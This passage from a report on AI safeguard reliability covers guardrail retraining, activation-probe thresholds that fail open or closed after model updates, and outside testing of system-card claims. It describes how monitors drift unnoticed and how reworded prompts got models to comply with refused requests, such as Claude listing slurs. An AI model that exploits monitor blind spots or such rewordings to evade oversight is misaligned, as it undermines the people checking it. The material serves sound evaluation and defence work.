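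A new version had to pass two checks before release. It needed an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat, and it could lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat compared with the version it replaced. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the guardrail misses harmful conversations and when it flags harmless ones. Ming and colleagues report these scores for six versions, each trained for one new threat:

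| Version | New threat | Previous version's score | New version's score | Version 6's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Second jailbreak technique | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
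| 6 | Third jailbreak technique | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

In these tests on real customer traffic, no update lowered the score for an earlier threat by as much as one point. This is good evidence that Sangfor could add new protections without losing earlier ones.

The release rule protected only against losses that Sangfor had a test for at the time. Between versions 1 and 2, the guardrail's score on a published form of the third jailbreak technique fell from 78.2 to 70.8. This didn't count as a regression because Sangfor hadn't yet added that technique to its list of threats. Version 5 at first scored only 93.5 on its own threat. Extra training raised that score to 98.4 and improved the scores for all four earlier threats, but the score for the third jailbreak technique fell again, from 73.2 to 68.7.

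F1 scores can also hide whether a guardrail tends to miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. The original version caught 97% of harmful conversations that used the second jailbreak technique, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones written in the same style. With gambling, it caught only 43% of harmful requests. A customer would need different warnings about these two weaknesses, so a card should give both rates, as the email filter's card does.

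Ming and colleagues do not describe a step for telling customers what changed. If a customer had noted in April that the guardrail missed most requests for help with gambling, the note would have been wrong after version 4, which caught 99% of them. With daily or even weekly updates, Sangfor would need to revise its stated limitations as part of each release.

### What developers leave out

Developers choose which problems to report and how much detail to give. After Anthropic published its postmortem on Claude Code, Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated it but didn't trust it to have covered everything. Others felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks. Users couldn't confirm that there were only three causes, just as customers of the companies Abraham and Bucknall studied can't confirm that they are using the model described in a safety evaluation.

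The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also involved faults that ordinary users could notice. People complain when a chatbot flatters them or a coding tool loses the context of its task. They are much less likely to notice that a filter has stopped catching attacks, and an attacker who gets past it has no reason to report the fault. Safeguards may therefore fail more often than these accounts suggest.

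The accounts also don't show how often updates go well. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, but it examined only the April failure in detail. That isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because the other four may have had faults that nobody noticed, and OpenAI didn't say how many smaller updates it had released.

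Sangfor comes closest to a full count. Its automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, before staff took over. But the published scores cover only six of the 14 successes. The count also covers only whether Sangfor closed each gap, so it doesn't show whether customers had an accurate description of the guardrail afterward.

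## Experiments on guardrails whose underlying model is replaced

In experiments in 2026, several researchers kept a guardrail fixed and replaced only the open-weight model beneath it. They tested activation probes, the kind of safeguard used in the hypothetical email filter.

### How an activation probe works

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind uses probes because they cost very little to run, since the model computes its activations anyway. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

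To build a simple probe, a developer collects a few thousand prompts labelled harmful or harmless and runs each one through the model. The developer records the hidden state at one layer, or stage of processing. In a mid-sized model, this is a list of about 4,000 numbers. A standard statistical method then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum, which is the prompt's score, tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The developer then scores a fresh set of harmless prompts and sets the flagging threshold so that about 1% of them reach it.

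The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Together they make up the operating point. False positives matter a lot because nearly all traffic is harmless. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold, they gave false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks.

Researchers often report a different number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. It is calculated without a threshold, so it can stay the same while the operating point changes.

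Suppose a probe has a threshold of 6, and a tester scores ten harmless prompts and four harmful ones. An update to the model then adds 2 to every score, or subtracts 2:

| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.975 |
| Add 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.975 |
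| Subtract 2 | −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 0.975 |

The harmful prompt scores higher in 39 of the 40 possible pairs, and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change that. But adding 2 to every score triples the false alarms, and subtracting 2 makes the probe miss half the harmful prompts.

A rise in scores multiplies the false-positive rate more when the threshold is stricter. If scores for harmless content follow a normal distribution, raising them all by one standard deviation increases a 5% false-positive rate to about 26%, roughly five times as high, and a 1% rate to about 9%, roughly nine times as high.

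### Shire and Kim's experiment

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often real updates have this effect. They tested 16 pairs of public models, each an older model and its replacement, and tested two of the pairs again on a second set of prompts, for 18 test cases in total. In each case they trained a probe on the older model, set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then ran the same probe and threshold on the newer model. They averaged the results over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

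Shire and Kim counted a threshold as failed if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. When the rate doubles, the guardrail *fails closed*, blocking harmless prompts it used to allow, and when the rate halves, it *fails open*, becoming more permissive than its developer intended.

The threshold failed in 8 of the 9 cases in the first phase of the study and in 3 of the 9 in the second. The largest rise came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, trained to follow requests, replaced the base model. The false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. No other case had a larger change in AUROC. The table shows seven of the 18 cases:

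| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
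| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over the random splits, so the first is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

In all ten cases that failed closed, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so customers would have had more false alarms but no loss of protection. After the update from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from about three-quarters to just over a third.

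Someone watching only AUROC would have missed both kinds of failure. *SIFT* (2026), which presents a detector for unfaithful reasoning, recommends checking a detector's AUROC every week and raising an alert if it drops by more than 0.05. None of the 18 updates would have set off that alert. The paper also recommends investigating any shift in the score distribution, which is much better suited to this problem.

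A small change in the average false-positive rate can hide a larger change for some users. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on the main test set rose by less than a fifth, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Programmers might therefore have noticed that the product had become worse.

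### Limits of the failure counts

The counts of 8 in 9 and 3 in 9 were not preregistered. Shire and Kim chose the doubling and halving cut-offs after seeing some first-phase results, and sorted the 18 cases into categories after they had all the scores. In four of the ten fail-closed cases, the range across random splits included values below a doubling.

The researchers registered the rule that selected the nine second-phase updates, along with several predictions about what would explain the changes, by committing dated entries to their own repository. This gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would. They report every entry, including failures. Of 107 predictions, 69 held and 24 failed outright. In at least 16 of those 24, they had predicted a larger effect than they found.

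The two phases' failure rates can't be compared directly because the phases differ in several ways, any of which could account for the gap. Every first-phase update started from a base model, and six of the seven replaced it with an instruction-tuned version. Most second-phase updates replaced one instruction-tuned model with another. First-phase models received the raw text of each prompt, while instruction-tuned models in the second phase received prompts in their usual chat format. The researchers also averaged the hidden states over different parts of the input in each phase and used mostly different prompts.

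Some separate evidence suggests that the kind of update matters. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous paper, under review in October 2026, which found that updates to an already fine-tuned model had less effect on a fixed threshold than updates to a base model.

The four second-phase cases in which one chat model was replaced with the next are the most relevant to a company making the same change. The threshold failed open for Mistral, failed closed for Llama, and held for Qwen and Phi. Four cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and the results depended on how the probe read the model. When Shire and Kim used only the last position in the formatted prompt and chose the probe's layer again, the thresholds for Llama and Qwen both failed open.

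The basic finding is more reliable than the exact counts. Running the same weights on a different type of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value, so hardware differences are unlikely to explain twofold to 17-fold changes. A more complex probe failed in seven of the nine first-phase cases, compared with eight for the simple one.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves. Training it on safety examples moved the false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as the same amount of training on general instructions. The threshold was furthest off after 25 training steps, the fewest they tried. An update that makes a model safer could therefore disrupt its guardrail, even if the update is small. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

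All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Shire and Kim assume that a developer keeps the same probe and threshold when the model changes, but they do not claim that any company does this. Sangfor, for example, retrains its guardrail often and tests each version before release.

### Why the rate changes, and how to detect it

The *two-moment model* explains most of the changes using two numbers: the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. An update can move all the scores up or down, and it can spread them out or squeeze them together. If the mean goes from μ₀ to μ₁ and the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, the model predicts each prompt's new score as

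new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ ÷ σ₀

For example, suppose scores for harmless inputs start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, so about 1% of these scores reach it. If the mean rises to 0.5, the false-positive rate becomes 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, the rate becomes 6.4%, because the wider spread puts more scores over the threshold.

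Shire and Kim tested this two-moment model at seven layers in each of the nine second-phase updates, after registering their predictions. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of the 63 tests, compared with 73.0% for an estimate based only on the change in the mean. Many of these tests were easy because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 tests where it had moved substantially, the figures were 77% and 41%. The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change that has already happened but can't forecast the next one.

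A developer can use the same two numbers to detect a failed threshold without labelling new data. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and calculates the new mean and standard deviation. Assuming a normal distribution, they estimate what share of harmless prompts now reach the threshold. The check raises an alarm if this estimate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

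Shire and Kim compared this check with three alternatives in 156 tests, covering many layers of the first-phase models:

| Check after an update | Failed thresholds flagged | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| False-positive rate estimated from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts that reach the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
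| General statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule scored badly because it tests for damage to the ranking, and there was very little. The general test flagged the most failures, but it also flagged almost half the thresholds that were still sound. A simple count did about as well as the estimate, so a developer may not need the statistics. The 156 tests come from the same nine cases, and Shire and Kim give no margins of error, so small differences between the checks mean little.

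Counting was imperfect partly because 1% of a modest sample is only a few prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless samples needed:

n ≈ 4 ÷ (r² × p)

Here p is the false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 samples. Shire and Kim's first phase used 1,000 prompts to set each threshold, which by Berlin's rule gives a relative error of about 63% at that rate. If a card reports a 1% false-positive rate from 1,000 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, even before the model changes.

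### What recalibration restores

After finding that a threshold has failed, the developer can reset it using the same stored prompts. The updated model scores the prompts, and the developer moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. In all nine first-phase cases, this returned the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target.

Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, proposes a broader version for detectors that a company retrains often. At each release, the developer converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 means 0.1%. Customers can then keep their thresholds when the detector changes. In a test on credit-card transactions, the 1% setting flagged 1.02% of legitimate payments that Berlin hadn't used to fit the scale. The test covered one fraud detector and one split of the data, so it doesn't show how well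 the method works for language models.

Recalibration on harmless prompts doesn't check whether the probe still catches harmful ones. In the Mistral case with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the update and the reset. On the second set of prompts, the figure fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven first-phase cases, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose, but a developer who tested only harmless prompts wouldn't know whether it had fallen. Berlin also treats detection as a separate question, noting that a detector that no longer catches anything could still be perfectly calibrated.

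A developer can check whether the probe still catches known attacks by also keeping labelled harmful prompts and scoring them after each update, though new attacks may look quite different. The stored harmless prompts also have to resemble real traffic. Shire and Kim report that in the anonymous paper, resetting a threshold with prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

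Automatic recalibration can also hide slow faults. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyzes monitors that continually adjust their thresholds to keep the alarm rate constant. A monitor that adapts to slow, harmless change will also adapt to a slow fault that resembles it, and the alarm rate will stay exactly on target as the fault develops. A company that reports only a steady 1% alarm rate has therefore given little evidence that its safeguard still works. People who can tamper with an update or with the stored prompts may also be able to defeat these checks.

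### Other studies of probes and changing models

Shire and Kim took their AUROC rule from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which found much more damage to rankings than they did. Duan trained probes for four purposes on two open-weight models, then changed the models in up to twelve ways. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in under 4% of tests after quantization, and in 43–54% after fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops that large in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe requests from unsafe ones.

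The two studies used different models, prompts and training data, and Shire and Kim couldn't determine why their fine-tuned models showed smaller drops in AUROC. The results are compatible, since a model update can disturb the ranking of inputs, the threshold or both. Duan didn't report the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, so some probes that passed the AUROC test may have had thresholds that no longer worked.

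Duan also tested a repair called *realignment*, which converts the new model's hidden states back into a form the old probe can use. It repaired the ranking in all 111 tests that needed it. But when Shire and Kim applied realignment to their own cases, it often left the false-positive rate wrong, so a developer who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one conversion method, and in 13 of the 27 with another.

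*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that a probe's AUROC can stay nearly the same on a new model while its false positive rate rises at a fixed threshold. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each one. On the main test set, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and Tsatsos concluded that developers could reuse the probes in these model families. However, on a separate set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29–42% on the base models and 38–68% on successors trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos advises recalibrating the threshold for each new dataset.

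How many harmful prompts a guardrail catches depends as much on the test prompts as on the model. Tsatsos set a probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection. At that threshold, the same probe on the same base model caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another collection.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, designed a probe that is easier to move between models. It describes each prompt by its similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts, so it doesn't depend on what particular numbers mean in one model's hidden states. These probes kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC advantage over chance when moved to a different model. This is useful for ranking prompts, but the developer would still have to measure the false-positive rate on the new model.

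Thresholds also transfer poorly between models outside safety. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for software that decides when to offer a user a hint. The threshold that produced a 2% false-alarm rate differed by more than a factor of three across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold.

### What a published rate should include

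AUROC was the most stable number in these experiments, but it is also the least useful to a customer. A card for the Mistral probe that gave only its AUROC, 0.92, would have remained almost exactly right after the update. Customers need the false-positive rate to plan for blocked requests, and a card that gave it as 1% would have been wrong by a factor of 15.

A coverage claim about a detector should therefore include the threshold, the model snapshot, and the rates measured with both. For example, a card could report that on the snapshot of 3 March, at a threshold of 2.33, the probe flagged 64 of 6,400 harmless prompts and 900 of 1,000 attacks from a named test set. Readers can use the counts to judge the margin of error.

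If the developer replaces the snapshot and recalibrates using only harmless prompts, the card can list the new threshold and false-positive rate. The figure of 900 in 1,000 still applies only to the old snapshot, and the developer should note this on the card until someone runs the attacks again.

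## Testing a model against the claims in its own system card

Outsiders can test a model against its system card without the developer's private test data. They identify the card's claims, find prompts that bear on each one, and send those prompts to the model. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, LEST, in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They used it to test Claude Opus 4.8 against Anthropic's card for that model, and GPT-5.5 against OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

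### From a sentence to a test

Software pulled 178 candidate statements from the parts of the two cards that deal with mental health, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias. Three researchers read all of them independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. They counted a statement as a claim if it asserted a result, property or behaviour of the model, or described its training. They excluded plans, example prompts, advice to users and descriptions of a test, which left 56 claims.

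The researchers then decided which of the 56 claims someone could test by prompting the model. They accepted 29, each of which contained a measurable rate or could be objectively confirmed or contradicted by some prompt. They ruled out 18 because they concerned something a user can't observe, such as the model's internal workings, or a testing process that outsiders can't repeat. They ruled out another six because they concerned a single component, such as a filter, and three because they were too subjective.

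Under these rules, the claim that the hypothetical email filter catches 90% of attacks isn't testable by prompting. An outsider can see whether the assistant obeys a hidden instruction, but when it doesn't, they can't tell whether the filter or the model stopped the attack. Such claims are still worth publishing, because the developer or an auditor with access to the filter can check them.

Moshood and colleagues then tried to match 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 unsafe requests, to the claims. They kept a match if at least two of three researchers thought the model's response would be evidence about the claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had any matching prompt. A prompt can easily be on the same topic as a claim without testing the claim. For example, a request for a suicide method tests whether the model refuses, but not whether it makes false promises about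 the confidentiality of crisis lines, a fault that Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.8 card.

Each claim also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a response passes or fails. Under LEST's oracle, a model fails a test if it complies with a request it should have refused. The researchers judged that such a failure would count against 11 of the 29 testable claims, and the benchmark had prompts for nine of those.

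Finally, software reworded the prompts, since a model may refuse one version of a request and answer another. It swapped in synonyms, added or removed adjectives and adverbs, switched between first and third person, paraphrased whole requests, and replaced one social group with another. For instance, a request for ways to filter out job applicants by gender became a request for ways to do it "quietly". The software discarded versions that were ungrammatical, too far from the original in meaning or too close to it in wording, which left 1,836 altered prompts. (Mutation testing of a safeguard, by contrast, alters the system and keeps the tests the same.)

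### What people confirmed

Claude refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three automatic judges then labelled the responses to the altered prompts and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a reworded one.

Three researchers checked each flagged case. They first asked whether the altered prompt was still a harmful request. Unless it clearly wasn't, they also asked whether the model had really helped with it. The answer to both questions was yes in only 19 of the 312 cases (6%).

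The most common problem, found in 159 cases, was that the rewording had made the request harmless. In a sample of 150 from all the altered prompts, 134 (89%) kept their harmful intent, compared with 88 of the 312 flagged prompts (28%). This difference makes sense, because a well-behaved model answers prompts that have become harmless, so the test's own mistakes are concentrated among the flagged cases. Repeating the prompts didn't remove these mistakes. When the researchers sent every flagged prompt four more times, the judges again saw compliance about 80% of the time.

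Tests can also count allowed behavior as a failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims that LEST could test by refusal. For the other three, Moshood and colleagues report that they observed no counterexample, which is weaker than saying the claims are true. Combining their results by topic shows how uneven the evidence is:

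| Model and topic | Claims tested by refusal | Claims contradicted | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mental health | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, harmful and violent content | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, bias | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 19 |

One response by Claude accounts for four of the six contradicted claims, because the researchers had matched its original prompt to all four. At least 10 of the 19 failures contradicted no claim. Six of these were Claude's failures on harmful and violent content, which came from prompts that matched neither of the claims on that topic. Another four were GPT-5.5's failures on bias, which contradicted no claim because the researchers had identified none about bias in its system card.

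The share of contradicted claims is a poor way to compare the safety of two models, because a developer could get a perfect result by publishing no testable claims.

### Oracles for rates and limitations

One failure is enough to refute a claim that a model always refuses, but not a claim about a rate. Anthropic reports that on the API, with no system prompt, Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly to 99.05% of single requests that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, or about one failure in every hundred. In LEST, Claude had one confirmed failure on 474 altered mental-health prompts, or about 0.2%. The two sets of prompts are too different to compare directly, but a single failure doesn't contradict the published rate.

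Stated limitations need yet another rule for judging test results. In the same card, Anthropic warns that models "will, without extensive jailbreaks, occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". If a tester gets Claude to comply once, the warning is correct. Moshood and colleagues therefore class the statement as testable, but leave it out of their refusal tests.

The warning would be wrong if the model almost never complied or if it complied often. To test for both, the developer has to give "occasionally" a range, such as 1% to 5% of attempts. If a tester made 300 attempts and the model refused every time, the warning would probably be out of date, because a model that complied 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of refusing all 300. If the model complied 40 times, the warning would be too mild.

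The attempts would also have to resemble the ones that led to the warning. Anthropic used other models to probe Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 sessions, in which they could write its system prompt and insert made-up replies from it earlier in the conversation. One-line benchmark prompts are much easier to refuse. Anthropic also relies on safeguards outside the model for weapons and similar topics, so a refusal on the API might come from a classifier, in which case the warning about the model itself could still be true.

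Testing other limitations requires expert knowledge or access to an older model. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 gave unconditional assurances about crisis-line confidentiality, or made inaccurate claims about disclosure, more often than Opus 4.7. To test that, someone who knows how crisis lines work would have to read both models' responses. Once Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.7, outsiders won't be able to test the comparison.

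Sometimes a claim's wording is too unclear to tell whether the model's behaviour matches it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses a judging model to check responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, and lets it label a response ambiguous, rather than compliant or non-compliant, when the spec doesn't make clear which applies. The same option would be useful for system cards, because it would show whether a sentence needs rewriting or the model's behaviour needs fixing.

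### How firm the contradictions are

The choice of oracle was the least reliable step in LEST. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the three researchers scored 0.912 on what counts as a claim and 0.856 on whether a claim is testable, but only 0.457 on whether refusal is a suitable oracle. If each researcher accepted about 11 of the 29 claims, a score of 0.457 means that any two of them disagreed on roughly one claim in four. A majority vote settles such disagreements but doesn't show who was right. Because the final count included only nine claims, a few different votes could change the result considerably.

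The contradicted claim about bias changes meaning when taken out of context. It comes from Anthropic's discussion of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes in answering questions about people. Some questions supply enough information to answer, and for others the right answer is "unknown". Opus 4.8 got 72.1% of the answerable questions right, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. In about 97% of its errors, it answered "cannot be determined". Anthropic concluded that the model abstains too often, "which reduces informativeness but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

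Moshood and colleagues read the end of that sentence as a claim about the model's outputs in general, and matched it to a request for ethnic slurs. Claude refused the original request but supplied a list when an altered prompt asked about a different ethnic group, and it did so again in all four repeat runs. This is a failure that customers would want to know about. But in context, "which" refers to abstaining, and a list of slurs doesn't show that abstaining leads to stereotyped answers. A fairer test would use BBQ's own questions and count how often the model wrongly picks the stereotyped person.

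Excluding this claim would leave five contradicted claims out of eight, four of which rest on one response. Moshood and colleagues could reply that a hurried customer might well read the sentence as a general assurance. That would be a good reason to reword it, even though the behaviour doesn't contradict what Anthropic meant.

The count of 19 failures is also uncertain, and probably too low. The researchers agreed only moderately on the flagged cases (0.557), and in 22 of them they were unsure or disagreed about whether the model had complied. They didn't read the roughly 3,100 responses that the automatic judges hadn't flagged. If 1% of those were real failures, the study missed 31, more than the 19 it found. LEST also excludes any original prompt that a model answered straight away. There were seven of these across the two models, and they could be the clearest counterexamples if the automatic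 labels are right.

### Mismatch and drift

LEST found a mismatch between claims and behaviour, but this doesn't show drift. Moshood and colleagues tested each model in a single round and don't say when. Claude may already have answered the same prompts the same way on 28 May 2026, when Anthropic published the card, in which case the claims were wrong from the start.

Rerunning the tests on each release would help tell the two apart, because a model whose claim had drifted would pass the first round and fail a later one. This works best with a fixed version, such as the dated GPT-5.5 snapshot the researchers used.

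Anthropic released Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, on 24 July 2026. Testing Opus 5 against its own system card would show whether the new claims are accurate, and testing it against Opus 4.8's card would show which assumptions customers should drop when they switch.

Later rounds would take less work than the first. People have already confirmed that 88 of the flagged prompts are still harmful requests, so for those they would only need to read the new responses. They would also need to add new prompts, since a developer could train its next model to refuse the published ones.

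### Tracing claims to requirements

A claim can also be weak because the card offers little evidence for it, and finding that out doesn't require any tests. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) identified 74 claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy, none of which OpenAI had stated as requirements. Two of the researchers, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, did the first reading, then settled the list with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings.

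The evidence was spread very unevenly across the requirements. Of the 74 claims, 29 supported a single requirement about chemical and biological capabilities. The requirement that GPT-5 be fair had only one supporting claim, which reported BBQ results, and the card did not define fairness. Another requirement came from a statement that OpenAI would keep researching emotional dependency. That statement describes a plan, so no behaviour of the model could contradict it, and LEST's rules would exclude it from the start.

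Khuu and colleagues also drew diagrams linking each conclusion to a strategy and its evidence. The fairness diagram has three boxes: the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, the strategy of benchmarking its biases, and the BBQ result. If someone finds a fault in the benchmark, nothing is left to support the conclusion. In the diagram for chemical and biological capabilities, about half the evidence concerns safeguards, so a change to a filter could undermine much of the argument even if the model's own scores stayed the same.

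Testers can misread a system card when they infer requirements from it. For example, Khuu and colleagues infer a requirement that GPT-5 should have "little to no" chemical and biological capability. But in the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI says it decided to treat `gpt-5-thinking` as having High capability in that area. OpenAI relies on safeguards to contain the risk and doesn't claim that the capability is almost absent. A tester who relied on the inferred requirement would report a contradiction that isn't in the card. Khuu and colleagues propose interviewing the people who write system cards to check such interpretations.

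Nine of the 22 requirements on their list compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example by requiring fewer hallucinations or better resistance to prompt injection. These requirements can be tested only while the earlier models are still available, and Facchini's repeated audit showed how quickly providers withdraw models.

Readers can also compare a card's summary with its detailed results, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* does for prompt injection. Anthropic writes in the summary that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but that safeguards close the gap in practice. Yet the essay points out that, with safeguards on, an attacker given 200 attempts against a model operating a computer succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 14.3% against Opus 4.7. The summary was therefore too broad when it was published, and a reader could discover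 this without prompting the model.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Moshood and colleagues recommend that developers describe behaviour an outsider can observe. A testable claim also needs numbers and defined terms. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported that in test conversations about disordered eating, the model "reliably declined to diagnose the user with an eating disorder". A user can observe a diagnosis, but the sentence doesn't specify how many conversations there were, how many failures "reliably" allows, or what counts as diagnosing someone.

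It also doesn't specify where the test took place. That matters because Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai, which the API doesn't apply, tells Claude that it can't diagnose mental health conditions.

A testable version, with invented figures, might read:

> We ran 300 English-language conversations about disordered eating on the released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, through the API with no system prompt. In 3 of them, the model told the user that they had, or probably had, an eating disorder. Two clinicians read every conversation. We did not test other languages.

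The oracle is now fairly clear. A response fails if it diagnoses the user, as in "You probably have anorexia," but not if it only suggests help, as in "It might help to talk to a doctor about this." Refusal would be the wrong oracle, since the model can discuss the user's eating at length without diagnosing anything. The last sentence is a stated limitation, so a company with Spanish-speaking users has reason to run its own test.

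Anthropic could publish some of the conversations so that outsiders could write similar ones. If a later test found five diagnoses in 300 comparable conversations, the difference from three could easily be due to chance. If it found 12, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and Anthropic would have to investigate and probably correct the figure. With the original wording, Anthropic could have kept describing the model as reliable even after that result.

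## Regression tests for safeguards whose outputs vary

A claim with numbers and defined terms can have its own regression test, which the developer reruns after every change. In ordinary software, one failure normally means something broke. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the developer has to decide how many failures, out of how many attempts, count as a change in behavior.

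### Linking each claim to a test

The developer can keep a register with one entry for each coverage claim and stated limitation. Each entry needs an identifier, the exact published sentence, the snapshot and configuration it describes, a test set, a pass rule, the date of the last run, and a rule for what happens if the test fails. For the hypothetical email filter, running on the snapshot of 3 March with a threshold of 2.33, the main parts of the register might look like this:

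| ID | Published sentence | Test set | Pass rule | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Flags 1% of harmless prompts | 6,400 harmless emails | Flags 0.7–1.3% | Revise the sentence; block the release if above 2% |
| F2 | Catches 90% of the attacks in an English test set | 1,000 English attacks | Catches 87–93% | Revise the sentence; block the release if below 85% |
| F3 | Does not detect attacks hidden in images | 100 image attacks | Catches fewer than 5 | Investigate, then revise the sentence |

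A test can fail even when the product has improved. If an update raises the catch rate to 95%, F2 fails, but the developer can release the update with a corrected sentence. If the rate falls to 80%, correcting the sentence isn't enough. In both cases the developer compares the result with the published figure, not with the previous release.

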